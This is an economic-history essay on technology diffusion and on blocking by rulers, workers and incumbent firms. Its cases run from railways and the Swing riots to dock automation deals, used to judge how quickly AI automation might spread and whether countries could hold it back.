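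Electricity also spread slowly inside American factories, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned shafts and belts that ran through the whole building. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which saved them little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Few wanted to pay for a new factory while the old one still worked. David attributes nearly all of the delay to replacing and redesigning factories in this way, and almost none to resistance.

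Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, conclude from such cases that the more restructuring a technology requires, the longer it takes to have its full effect. If they are right, the most valuable technologies could take longer to have their full effect than modest ones, because they change more of how people work. This is compatible with Griliches's findings on hybrid corn, because he compared the same technology in different places, where it required much the same changes.

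### Telephone switching

The automation of telephone switching is a closer precedent for AI automation, because it replaced people in one of the most common jobs for young American women. In 1930 the US telephone industry employed nearly 190,000 operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger had invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

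Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigate why this took so long. In the early years the machines weren't good enough, and AT&T's tests in the 1900s found no real savings. The company also had to change almost everything connected to the switchboard. Operators timed calls, wrote out the bills and helped callers who didn't know the number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T put letters beside the numbers.

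By 1917 AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%, and the company recommended it for large cities. Manual switching got much harder as a city grew, because 45,000 subscribers can make about a billion different connections. Automatic switching reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the remaining delay to small exchanges, where the machines weren't profitable until they improved or the local market grew.

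AT&T also met some resistance. Regulators had to approve price changes, newspapers reported the job losses each time an exchange converted, and AT&T's executives faced the operators' union at congressional hearings. Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate how long this delayed adoption, but they consider reorganisation and cost much more important. They argue that price regulation encouraged AT&T to buy machines, because the company could use the investment to justify higher rates.

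Feigenbaum and Gross may underestimate the role of regulation in one respect. Some small independent telephone companies were using Strowger's switches well before AT&T, and a 1913 settlement with the government effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross think AT&T's size made adoption easier. But because it had so few rivals, AT&T could also reorganise slowly without losing many customers.

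### The spread of AI so far

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT. Firms have been slower to adopt it, and Allen estimates that about 18% of US firms had done so by the end of 2025. This makes sense because a person can start using a chatbot without changing anything else, much as a farmer could try a bag of hybrid seed, while a firm that wants AI to take over a whole job has to change other things too, more like AT&T did.

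The older studies give a rough idea of how long adoption by firms might take. If the share of firms using AI rose from 18% as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa, it would pass 90% in 2029. At the speed of a railway innovation with p at 1.5, it would do so in about 2044. Both dates assume that every firm eventually adopts AI, and neither is an estimate of when AI would be doing most of the work. Metcalfe reports that over 70% of the 30 railways in one of Mansfield's studies took more than eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives.

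Small firms may face the same problem as small telephone exchanges. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises the computer-vision study behind Acemoglu's low estimate, and describes a bakery whose five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system could save the owner about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. The researchers found that the share of vision work worth automating, measured by pay, could rise from 23% to 88% if suppliers sold systems to whole industries. Today's general-purpose models need much less customising, so the 23% is probably too low now. The bakery's barrier is cost, which repealing a law wouldn't remove.

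Software development is a useful test because little regulation could delay it. Programmers don't need a licence, and most software needs no official approval. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

This could happen because writing code is only part of a team's work. Suppose a team spent 36% of its time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and fixing problems. If AI made the writing 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, the team could release about 30% more software. The real gap may be smaller than the difference between the two percentages, because 180% is the top of the range and a release may now contain more than it used to. The gap could also shrink as AI takes over testing and teams reorganise.

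Regulation can explain very little of this gap. Social resistance is harder to rule out, because having a colleague review new code before release is a professional norm as well as a way to catch mistakes. The software figures suggest that if a hospital had a similar gap, some of it would remain even without medical licensing laws.

### How far the evidence on profit reaches

The studies of corn and industrial machinery can't simply be extended to gains as large as those Shulman expects. Mansfield plotted the railway equation only for values of p between 1.3 and 2. At a p of 10, the equation implies that adoption would go from 10% to 90% of major railways in about 11 months. The diesel locomotive took about 15 years to reach them all, and manufacturers could hardly have built enough engines in 11 months, whatever the demand.

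Hybrid corn comes closer to the returns that AI might offer a single firm. Griliches reports estimates that farmers in Kansas earned 300% to 1,000% on the extra cost of the seed. A firm that spent $15,000 a year on an AI system to replace a worker who cost $80,000 would earn about 430%. Even so, the switch to hybrid corn took four years in Iowa and longer in most other places. Hybrid seed also produced only about a fifth more corn from the same land. None of these studies covers a technology that multiplied a whole country's income within a few decades, so they can't show whether gains that large would speed adoption further.

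These studies give good reason to expect firms to automate first where it saves them the most, provided the law allows it. They are much weaker evidence that profitable technologies overcome organised opposition, because the farmers and firms studied mostly made their own decisions and kept the gains. The late arrival of hybrid seed in the Southeast, and perhaps the slow pace of the railways, suggest that opposition can delay even a very profitable technology.

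## When workers, rulers and incumbent firms blocked profitable machines

Iowa farmers chose their own seed and kept the extra harvest. But a machine would often hurt people who can keep it out. When such people use political power to stop a technology, economists call it blocking.

People who stand to lose from a new technology have reason to resist it if they don't expect a share of the gains, however much it raises total income. The winners could fully compensate them and still be better off, but compensation usually comes after the machines are in use, when the losers may no longer have the power to insist on it.

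### Rulers who fear losing power

Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson built a theory of blocking on this problem of trust. In the model in Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, a ruler also owns the country's only manufacturer, and a rival has a better technology. The ruler can spend C to keep the rival out, or can let the rival in and tax the new business. The ruler blocks if

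(q − s)T + P − sR > C

q is the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking the technology, and s is the chance after allowing it. T is what the ruler collects from the public while in power, P is the profit from the old business, and R is the tax revenue from the new business.

If the ruler's position were perfectly safe, q and s would both be 1 and the first term would disappear. The ruler would then admit any technology for which R exceeds P. So a powerful group that loses money to a machine needn't block it, as long as the group stays powerful enough to tax the gains. A group without power can't block anything. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect blocking from people who hold power and fear they will lose it because of the technology.

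Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler who blocks a new technology earns 100 and has a 90% chance of staying in power to collect it, so blocking is worth 90. Adopting the technology would raise the ruler's earnings to 130 but cut the chance of staying in power to 60%, so adoption is worth 78. The ruler blocks it, even though the country would be richer with it. If adoption raised earnings to 1,000 instead, it would be worth 600 and the ruler would adopt. A foreign threat can also change the decision. If a country without the technology were so likely to lose a war that the ruler's chance of staying in power fell to 50%, blocking would be worth only 50, and the ruler would adopt because adoption is worth 78.

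In this example, the ruler gains from adoption once it raises earnings above 150, because it cuts the ruler's chance of survival by a third. A hundredfold rise in earnings would make adoption worthwhile for any ruler whose chance of survival stayed above 0.9%. This supports Shulman's view that large enough gains overcome resistance. The algebra in the 2000 paper also supports it, since a more productive technology raises R.

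The example assumes that ten times the income is ten times as good. A ruler who already lives in a palace may value the extra income less than that, especially if losing power means exile or death. If earning 1,000 felt only 1.4 times as good as earning 100, adoption would be worth 84 and the ruler would block it after all.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) adds political competition and foreign threats to the theory. Rulers who face strong competitors adopt new technology because they would otherwise be replaced. Firmly entrenched rulers adopt it too, because it can't unseat them. Rulers in between block it, because they are secure enough to survive a stagnant economy but not a changing one. They are also more likely to block if power brings them a large income from the old economy, such as rents from land that serfs work. In one version of the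 model, blocking eventually ends by itself. Each new ruler adopts the latest technology on taking over, and at some point the economy is productive enough that even an insecure ruler gains more by adopting than by blocking. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this can take a very long time.

### Railways in Russia and the Habsburg Empire

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical test is the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km. The Habsburg Empire, which ruled much of central Europe, had 1,357 km, and Russia had 501 km. The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Officials under Tsar Nicholas I feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move around.

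Landowners in Britain and Germany also stood to lose from industry, which drew workers off the land and in time lowered rents, but they didn't stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this was because they expected to stay in power. The House of Lords protected the British aristocracy into the twentieth century, and Prussian landowners allied with industrialists, which later won them tariffs on imported grain.

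Russia changed course after its defeat in the Crimean War in 1856. Tsar Alexander II concluded that a backward country couldn't defend itself, began a large programme of railway building and freed the serfs. By 1870 Russia had more than 10,000 km of track. Japan's rulers began to industrialise after American warships arrived in 1853. The Habsburg government changed its policy under domestic rather than foreign pressure, after the revolution of 1848. The tsars had good reason to fear industry, since factory workers played a large part in the revolutions of 1905 and 1917, but the dynasty survived for 60 years after it began to industrialise.

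Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of this history "necessarily speculative", and some of the facts fit it poorly. Francis approved a horse-drawn railway in 1824, and the Habsburg state began building its own lines in 1841, seven years before the revolution. Nicholas ordered the railway from St Petersburg to Moscow over his finance minister's objections, and it opened in 1851, before the Crimean War. Both empires were also much poorer than Britain and would have built less track under any ruler. Arslanov (2016) finds a systematic bias in how Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the cases behind their wider theory of institutions. Fear of revolution probably delayed railways in both empires by some years but didn't prevent them.

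Even a delay of that kind had higher stakes than nuclear power did. Russia's industrial output per person was about an eighth of Britain's in 1860, according to estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce, and its income per person was about a third of Britain's in 1870. Earlier railways would have closed only part of that gap. Still, Russia's government feared for its survival and held back the technologies that were making its rivals rich, for long enough to harm its own army.

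### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Printing with movable type spread across Europe within a few decades of Gutenberg's first books in the 1450s. In the Ottoman Empire, no Muslim printer received permission to print in Arabic script until 1727, when the sultan licensed Ibrahim Müteferrika to publish books on subjects other than religion. This looks like a delay of more than 250 years.

In 2012, Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin offered an explanation close to Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Religious scholars told the public that the sultan's rule was legitimate, which made it cheaper for him to collect taxes. The scholars' authority depended on their control of handwritten books and oral teaching, and mass printing would have weakened it. Guns did not threaten that authority, and the sultans adopted them quickly. By the eighteenth century the sultans could rely more on other supporters,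 such as powerful provincial families, so printing had become less dangerous to them.

In 2017, Kathryn Schwartz found no reliable evidence that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 or that his son renewed the ban in 1515, although historians had long repeated both claims. Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early 1500s, so the authorities tolerated presses. Low demand may explain part of the delay in adopting printing, because few people could read and many readers preferred manuscripts. Müteferrika published only 17 titles, and part of his stock was still unsold when he died.

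*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) reports that the guild of scribes in Paris delayed printing there by 20 years. The scribes had a strong motive to resist, but printers in other cities could supply the same readers, and the French king didn't depend on scribes to stay in power.

### Companies that protect an older technology

These cases can't show how much blocking matters in general, because historians tend to record the dramatic ones. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, looked for its effect in data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They tested for this effect indirectly because lobbying records don't go back that far.

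In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2006) reason that an industry will pay politicians to obstruct a rival only if obstruction might keep its customers. A tax or a refused permit can be enough when the new technology is only slightly better, but customers will switch to a vastly better one anyway, so lobbying against it wastes money. Lobbying also costs more where judges punish bribery or voters can remove politicians. So if lobbies matter, courts and democracy should speed up the spread of technologies that have a close older rival more than those that don't.

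In the data, technologies with a close rival were helped more than others by effective courts and democracy, and slowed more by military rule and legislatures with few constraints. Telephones and lorries had close rivals. The technologies without one include the telegraph, which cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and the Bessemer process, which made five tons of steel in half an hour when the older method took two weeks to make 50 pounds.

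In China, boat owners and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal fought the railways by withholding permits, and opponents blew up bridges. By the end of the nineteenth century China had 829 km of track, while Spain, about a nineteenth of its size, had 13 times as much. Comin and Hobijn attribute Spain's faster progress to a lack of navigable rivers, so no boat owners lobbied against trains. They say the same of Portugal, although boats carried port wine down the Douro throughout this period. China's government also feared that railways would help foreign armies and traders reach the interior. In 1877 officials bought the country's first commercial railway, near Shanghai, and tore it up. Large-scale construction began only after Japan defeated China in 1895, much as Russia's did after the Crimean War.

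This research supports the rule in the Mechanize essay that a technology without a close substitute is hard to stop. But the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of countries. Comin and Hobijn used ratings of court quality from 1980 to 1983 to analyse two centuries of history. Their classification of technologies is also debatable. They class industrial robots, which raised productivity up to fourfold, as vastly better than what came before, but class aeroplanes, which were four or five times as fast as earlier transport, as having close substitutes.

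More importantly for AI, politicians in Comin and Hobijn's model can raise the cost of a new technology but can't ban it, and the model assumes that every new technology eventually spreads. It can therefore explain delay, but it can't show whether a ban could last. It also covers only producers who want to protect their profits, whereas many employers would be customers for AI automation and would lobby for it. The closest match to the Chinese boat owners may be professional bodies, whose members sell the work that AI would do.

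### The Luddites and the army

Workers have usually had less political power than rulers or companies. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, as people who lost money to machines but couldn't stop them. In Nottinghamshire they wrecked stocking frames, many of an old design, to protest against low pay and shoddy goods. In Yorkshire they attacked machines that replaced croppers, the skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth.

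The croppers had first asked Parliament to enforce a statute from the 1550s that banned gig mills, which raised the surface of the cloth before trimming. Parliament instead repealed the old woollen laws in 1809. In 1812 it made breaking frames a capital crime, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Judges at York had 17 men hanged in January 1813. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) quotes figures in which the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817.

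The Luddites fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well. They had no vote, and the landowners who controlled Parliament didn't expect shearing machines to remove them from power. The case also shows that an old law gives little protection if the government wants the machines. The gig mill statute had been in force for more than 250 years, but Parliament repealed it soon after workers tried to use it.

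### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers who targeted threshing machines in 1830 had more success than the Luddites, although they were poorer and had no more political power. The machines separated grain from its husks, which labourers did by hand in winter, when there was little other work. This work could provide half of their income for the season. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

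The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from Captain Swing, the invented leader whose name the rioters signed on threatening letters. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines by the end of the year. The army eventually put the riots down. Courts passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 19. They also transported about 500 people to Australia.

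To find out whether threshing machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth searched old newspapers for farm sales and advertisements that mentioned the machines. They combined these with official farming surveys to map the machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

That difference alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine at the time, and English farmers grew it mostly on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had been no more prone to unrest before then. They estimate from this comparison that each recorded machine led to more than six additional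 riots. The effect of each actual machine was probably much smaller. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertisements that mentioned one, so each machine in the data may stand for several that weren't advertised in the newspapers.

Riots were less common where displaced workers could find other work nearby. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep.

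The historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote in 1952 that the threshing machines never returned on anything like the old scale. Voth and Caprettini (2017), in a working paper revised in 2019, tested this with newspaper advertisements from 1832 to 1853, for parishes within 35 km of an attack. Parishes at an average distance from an attack adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than parishes where rioters had broken machines. The affected parishes also had fewer inventors who took out patents over the following ten years.

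These results deserve some caution because the main text of the 2020 article omits them, and because farmers who feared arson might have kept a machine but stopped advertising it, which would make adoption look slower than it was. If the estimate is roughly right, a few months of violence reduced the use of a profitable machine for two decades, even though the government sided with the machine's owners.

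This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people without power can't block a technology. The labourers couldn't change the law, but they could burn haystacks at night, and no army could guard every farm in southern England. Some magistrates even advised farmers to give up their machines for the sake of peace, until the home secretary told them to stop. A Yorkshire mill owner, by contrast, could hire guards and bar the doors. Machines were easier to resist when they were scattered among many owners who had to live near the workers the machines displaced.

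### Cotton mills in India

The most persistent resistance may have come from workers who did not break machines. Around 1910, cotton mills around the world used much the same machines, most of them British. The economic historian Gregory Clark found in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987) that a worker in New England did as much as nearly six workers in India. Indian mills put far more people on each machine, so they gained little from India's low wages.

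Clark and Susan Wolcott later examined why this lasted. Output per worker in Bombay's mills hardly rose between 1890 and the late 1930s, while in Japan, where mills had started at a similar level, it more than doubled. Clark and Wolcott found little wrong with the Indian managers' other decisions and concluded that the workers wouldn't accept fewer people on the machines. When Bombay's mill owners tried to give each worker more spindles and looms in 1928, a strike shut most of the city's mills for about six months.

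Wolcott suggested in 1994 that Japanese workers resisted less because they had less to lose. Most were young women who expected to leave the mill within a few years. Indian mill hands were mostly men who expected to stay, and who often found jobs there for relatives. If a mill needed half as many workers, an Indian family could lose its livelihood, while a Japanese mill could recruit fewer young women the next year.

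Economists still disagree about how much of the gap came from resistance. Low wages gave Indian owners less reason to save labour, and poorly paid workers may have been too badly fed to do more. From the 1920s the colonial government also raised tariffs on Japanese cloth, which protected mills that hadn't improved. But if Clark and Wolcott are even partly right, workers with no legal right to their jobs kept a large amount of work for people for almost 50 years. A survey of machine adoption would not have shown this, because the mills already had the machines.

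### Two dock settlements

Employers can also pay workers to accept machines. In 1960, dockers on the US West Coast handled most cargo by hand, and their union's rules required large crews and sometimes made them unload and reload the same goods. The union's leader, Harry Bridges, thought that machines would come whatever the union did, and that it should sell its consent while it still could. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund retirement bonuses for older dockers and a guaranteed minimum income for the rest. They also promised not to lay off any fully registered worker because of the machines. In return, the union gave up most of its restrictive rules.

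Productivity then rose much faster than either side had expected, according to *The Box* (2006), Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container. The employers saved far more than they paid, and many dockers came to think they had settled for too little. In 1971 the union struck for more than four months, partly over who would load the containers. But it went on trading consent for pay and job guarantees, and a 2008 contract confirmed the employers' right to automate. Los Angeles and Long Beach now have terminals where cranes and vehicles move containers without drivers.

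Dockers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract that limits automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and members approved the contract in February 2025. It raises wages by about 62% over six years and, until it expires in September 2030, bans equipment that works without any human operator. Employers may install some partly automated cranes, but they must create union jobs alongside them.

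These dockers therefore got a large pay rise without having to accept the machines. They could win this because a strike stops a huge amount of trade, while their wages are a small part of the cost of shipping goods. The ban may also cost employers little, since a 2021 study by the International Transport Forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than others. If machines became much better than people at the work, employers would have more reason to sit out a long strike, and could afford to pay the union much more to accept them.

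The West Coast agreement shows that compensation can work, but the conditions were favourable. The employers dealt with one union that could speak for nearly all the workers. They paid much of the money while the machines were still arriving, and the union could strike if the payments stopped. Cargo was also growing, so employers could keep their promise not to lay anyone off. In nineteenth-century England, nobody could have made such a deal with farm labourers scattered across thousands of parishes.

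### Voters who would lose their wages

AI automation could hurt more people than the machines in any of these cases. The croppers were a few thousand men without votes, whereas most voters in a modern democracy live on wages or depend on someone who does. If AI could do nearly all paid work, replacing people with machines would produce both the growth in the most optimistic forecasts and the largest losses of wages.

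Larger gains also let the winners compensate the losers with a smaller share of what they gain. Suppose a country earns 100, of which 60 is wages. If AI raises the total to 110 but cuts wages to 40, the owners of the machines gain 30 and would have to give up two-thirds of it to restore workers' incomes. If AI raises the total to 1,000 and cuts wages to 10, the owners gain 950 and could restore workers' incomes with about 5% of it.

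Workers would also need less trust in the second case. Suppose the owners of the machines promise workers a total income of 65 in the first case and 300 in the second. Workers who care only about their average income should accept the 65 if they think the promise is at least 80% likely to be kept, and the 300 if they think it is at least 17% likely. Real voters would probably want better odds than 17%, because a broken promise would leave them with a sixth of their old income.

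Raquel Fernández and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 how people can also vote against a change that would benefit most of them. Suppose 40 out of 100 voters know that automation will bring them $5,000 a year. Among the other 60, 20 will gain $5,000 and 40 will lose $5,000, but none of them knows which. Each of the 60 expects to lose about $1,700 on average, so the proposal fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained. If the winners gained $15,000 instead, the uncertain voters would expect to gain about $1,700 on average, and the proposal would pass.

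The people who lose work to AI might also never form a majority. If AI replaced translators one year and accountants the next, each group would be a small minority, and everyone else would enjoy cheaper services. The Luddites faced a similar problem, since most of the public gained from cheap cloth. The Swing riots suggest that opposition would be stronger if many jobs disappeared at once and displaced workers had no other work to turn to. Workers displaced by earlier machines could usually find other jobs eventually, but AI able to do almost any job would take over those jobs too.

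Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning about rulers also applies to workers who can strike, although their model doesn't cover this situation directly because its citizens all gain from new technology. Automation would take away these workers' power, because they can't shut down a port by refusing work that machines already do. This gives them a reason to resist early, even if employers offer generous terms. Bridges made his deal in 1960, while employers still needed dockers, and the union could enforce it because employers continued to need some of them.

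In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers what might happen after workers lose this power. Governments and the rich have always depended on ordinary people to produce goods and fight wars. In Carvalho's account, advanced economies built welfare states largely to head off socialist revolutions. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, those in charge would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, but voters could want protection against it even if they think it unlikely, and blocking automation is one way to get it.

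Workers who lose their jobs can no longer strike, but they can still vote. Governments in rich democracies pay pensioners generously because they vote in large numbers. If elections still decide who governs, replaced workers could vote to tax the gains from AI, which in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory removes their reason to block it. A government could make its promise to share those gains easier to believe by giving people shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that owns them, before their jobs disappear.

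Alaska has tried something similar. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue, and no governor has dared to abolish it. But in 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no constitutional right to the full amount. Most Alaskans received the dividend on top of a wage. People with no wage would have far more to lose from such a cut, and would probably want a firmer guarantee before they gave up the power to block the machines.

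## Whether competition between countries and firms undoes local restrictions

If one port bans automated cranes while another nearby installs them and cuts its prices, shipping lines will move to the cheaper port, and the first port will have to drop its ban or lose trade. Shulman's haven argument depends on the same pressure working between countries.

Competition puts pressure on a local restriction only if customers can buy from a rival elsewhere, or if the technology gives the rival a military advantage, which a country can't escape by refusing to trade. The rival must also be free of similar restrictions. If two ports both ban automation, for example, neither loses business to the other because of the ban. A restriction gives way sooner if people at home can easily evade it.

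### Brazilian ore and the work rules of the Great Lakes

The clearest case of competition ending rules that kept work for people comes from the iron mines around the Great Lakes. For nearly a century, distance protected these mines from foreign rivals in supplying the region's steelmakers, as Schmitz recounts in *What Determines Productivity?* (2005). In 1994, the year with the best figures, Brazilian ore sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, including $6.50 for shipping. Shipping a ton to Chicago cost $24.35, so a Brazilian mine would send ore there only if the price was above $55.88. Local mines could therefore charge up to 47% more than the European price before facing Brazilian competition.

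Union contracts at the mines strictly limited who could do what. A machine operator couldn't make even simple repairs and had to wait for a specialist to travel to the site. Repair workers were divided into close to 30 job classifications, and each could do only the jobs in his own. At many mines, about half of the staff did repairs.

In the early 1980s, steel production collapsed in Europe and the United States. Ore prices in Europe fell with it, and Brazilian producers began offering ore in Chicago for less than the local price. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines. The union and the companies then loosened work rules, and output per worker, which had barely changed in the previous decade, doubled within a few years. Total employment at the largest Minnesota mine fell by half, yet the mine returned to its earlier output. Its repair staff fell from half of the workforce to a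 quarter, so about three in four repair jobs disappeared.

Schmitz checks the other likely explanations for the gain. Technology hardly changed in those years, and closing the worst mines accounts for little of the gain. Mines in Australia and Brazil, which faced no such threat, improved little. Together, these findings make a strong case that competition was the cause.

*Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) models the same episode, starting from the fact that companies and unions had divided the industry's surplus between them. When cheap foreign ore shrank that surplus, both sides had less to protect.

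The ore could be shipped, Brazil had no such work rules, and the people who had to give way could negotiate directly with each other without waiting for a legislature to repeal anything. A licensing law would probably last longer under the same pressure, because the firms it hurts can't change it themselves. The old rules also survived for as long as distance kept competitors out, and distance still keeps competitors out of much of the work that AI might do.

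### Machines and codes that governments tried to keep at home

Britain's bans on exporting machinery are the usual example of a restriction that competition defeated. They began in 1719, when Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries, at first mainly to keep ironfounders and watchmakers, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. After 1750 Parliament also banned the export of textile tools and machines.

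Evasion was easy because much of the technology was in people's heads. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of the next year, about two decades after Richard Arkwright patented the original. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses Board of Trade records to show that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. From 1824, for instance, an engineer could legally move to Belgium and build a machine there that he still couldn't legally ship from Manchester.

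Many British industrialists opposed the bans too. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, this was partly because the bans cost them sales and encouraged other countries to develop their own machines. Parliament repealed the last of the machinery bans in 1843.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in eight days with spare computers. American firms had to sell a weak version abroad and a strong one at home, while foreign firms could sell strong encryption to anyone. By 1999 a George Washington University survey had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

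US export controls on encryption were easy to evade. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program in 1991, and it was soon in use abroad. Supporters later printed the source code of a newer version as books, which the rules didn't cover, and scanned them back into computers in Europe. The US government tried to remove the disadvantage of restricting exports alone by getting other countries to do the same, and in 1998 it persuaded 32 of them to accept some limits. But in January 2000 it dropped most of its controls on ordinary commercial products.

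Like Britain's bans, the encryption controls were aimed at foreigners, so they are weak evidence about whether a country can refuse a technology at home. Both cases are better evidence about how long a restriction can last when some people evade it. Software is among the easiest products to copy and trade, and its makers lobbied hard against the controls, yet the controls held back American exports for most of a decade. Britain's bans on machinery lasted much longer.

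### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. The block gave economists a small experiment in the effects of a national restriction on AI.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block. A fall in output in Italy alone would probably be due to the block. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new version of some software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their total activity didn't change. Italians also looked for ways round the block.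 Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day, and the use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%.

People still quote the 50% figure, but Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They used data on over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, though the chance that a developer closed a reported bug or task on a given day fell from about 1.4% to 1.0%. Less experienced developers got more done, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they couldn't recognise. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimates that productivity in Italy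 fell by 8.7% immediately after the block.

The three results differ in the size and even the direction of the effect. This isn't surprising, because the block was short and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard. The AI of early 2023 was also far weaker than today's, so Italy gave up very little. Competition can't have ended the block, because four weeks was too short for foreign firms to take customers.

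The experiment is most useful as evidence about evasion. Individuals got around the block within days, but Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their own networks, so much of the evasion was probably on private devices. An employee can use a VPN to get help with a piece of code, but a bank could not replace its loan officers with a forbidden AI system without its auditors seeing it.

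### Why most countries have no nuclear weapons

Most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so, though people often cite these weapons to argue that states always adopt decisive technologies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. In the 2000s international officials cited estimates that around 40 countries could build them, but only nine have them today.

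Alliances explain much of why more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend more than 30 allies, including Germany and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so these countries get most of the protection without building their own. The United States can also threaten to withdraw that promise. South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes and stopped under American pressure. South Africa, which had no such ally, built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, when the threats it faced were receding and apartheid was ending.

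The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, dealt with the fear that a neighbour might be building a bomb in secret. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Sweden, which had worked on a bomb for years, gave up the idea and joined. North Korea joined too, but later left and built a bomb. It's hard to say how much the treaty achieved by itself, since many of the countries that signed had already decided against the bomb.

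Alliances and treaties might do the same for the military side of AI automation. A small country under American protection doesn't need the best military AI of its own, and even a great power could automate its army while keeping human nurses and teachers. But an ally would have no reason to make up the income that a country lost by refusing automation. Nuclear weapons also earn nothing for private firms, so no industry lobbied Sweden's parliament for permission to use them. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, but an AI system that does accounting looks much like any other software.

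The history of nuclear weapons shows that states can forgo even a decisive military advantage if others guarantee their security, but it is poor evidence about whether they would forgo large economic gains.

### Work that has no foreign rival

If one country lets AI do engineering design and another doesn't, the second country's manufacturers will buy foreign designs or lose sales to firms that do. The same goes for software, translation, bookkeeping and most of what factories make.

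Countries with looser rules can't supply services that are performed where the customer is, such as nursing, care for the old, school teaching, buses, taxis, haircuts and house repairs. Health and education alone employ more than a fifth of American workers. A rule that keeps such work for people makes it more expensive, but for every local provider alike, so none loses customers to a rival that ignores the rule. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has survived for more than 75 years even though drivers can cross into states that allow self-service.

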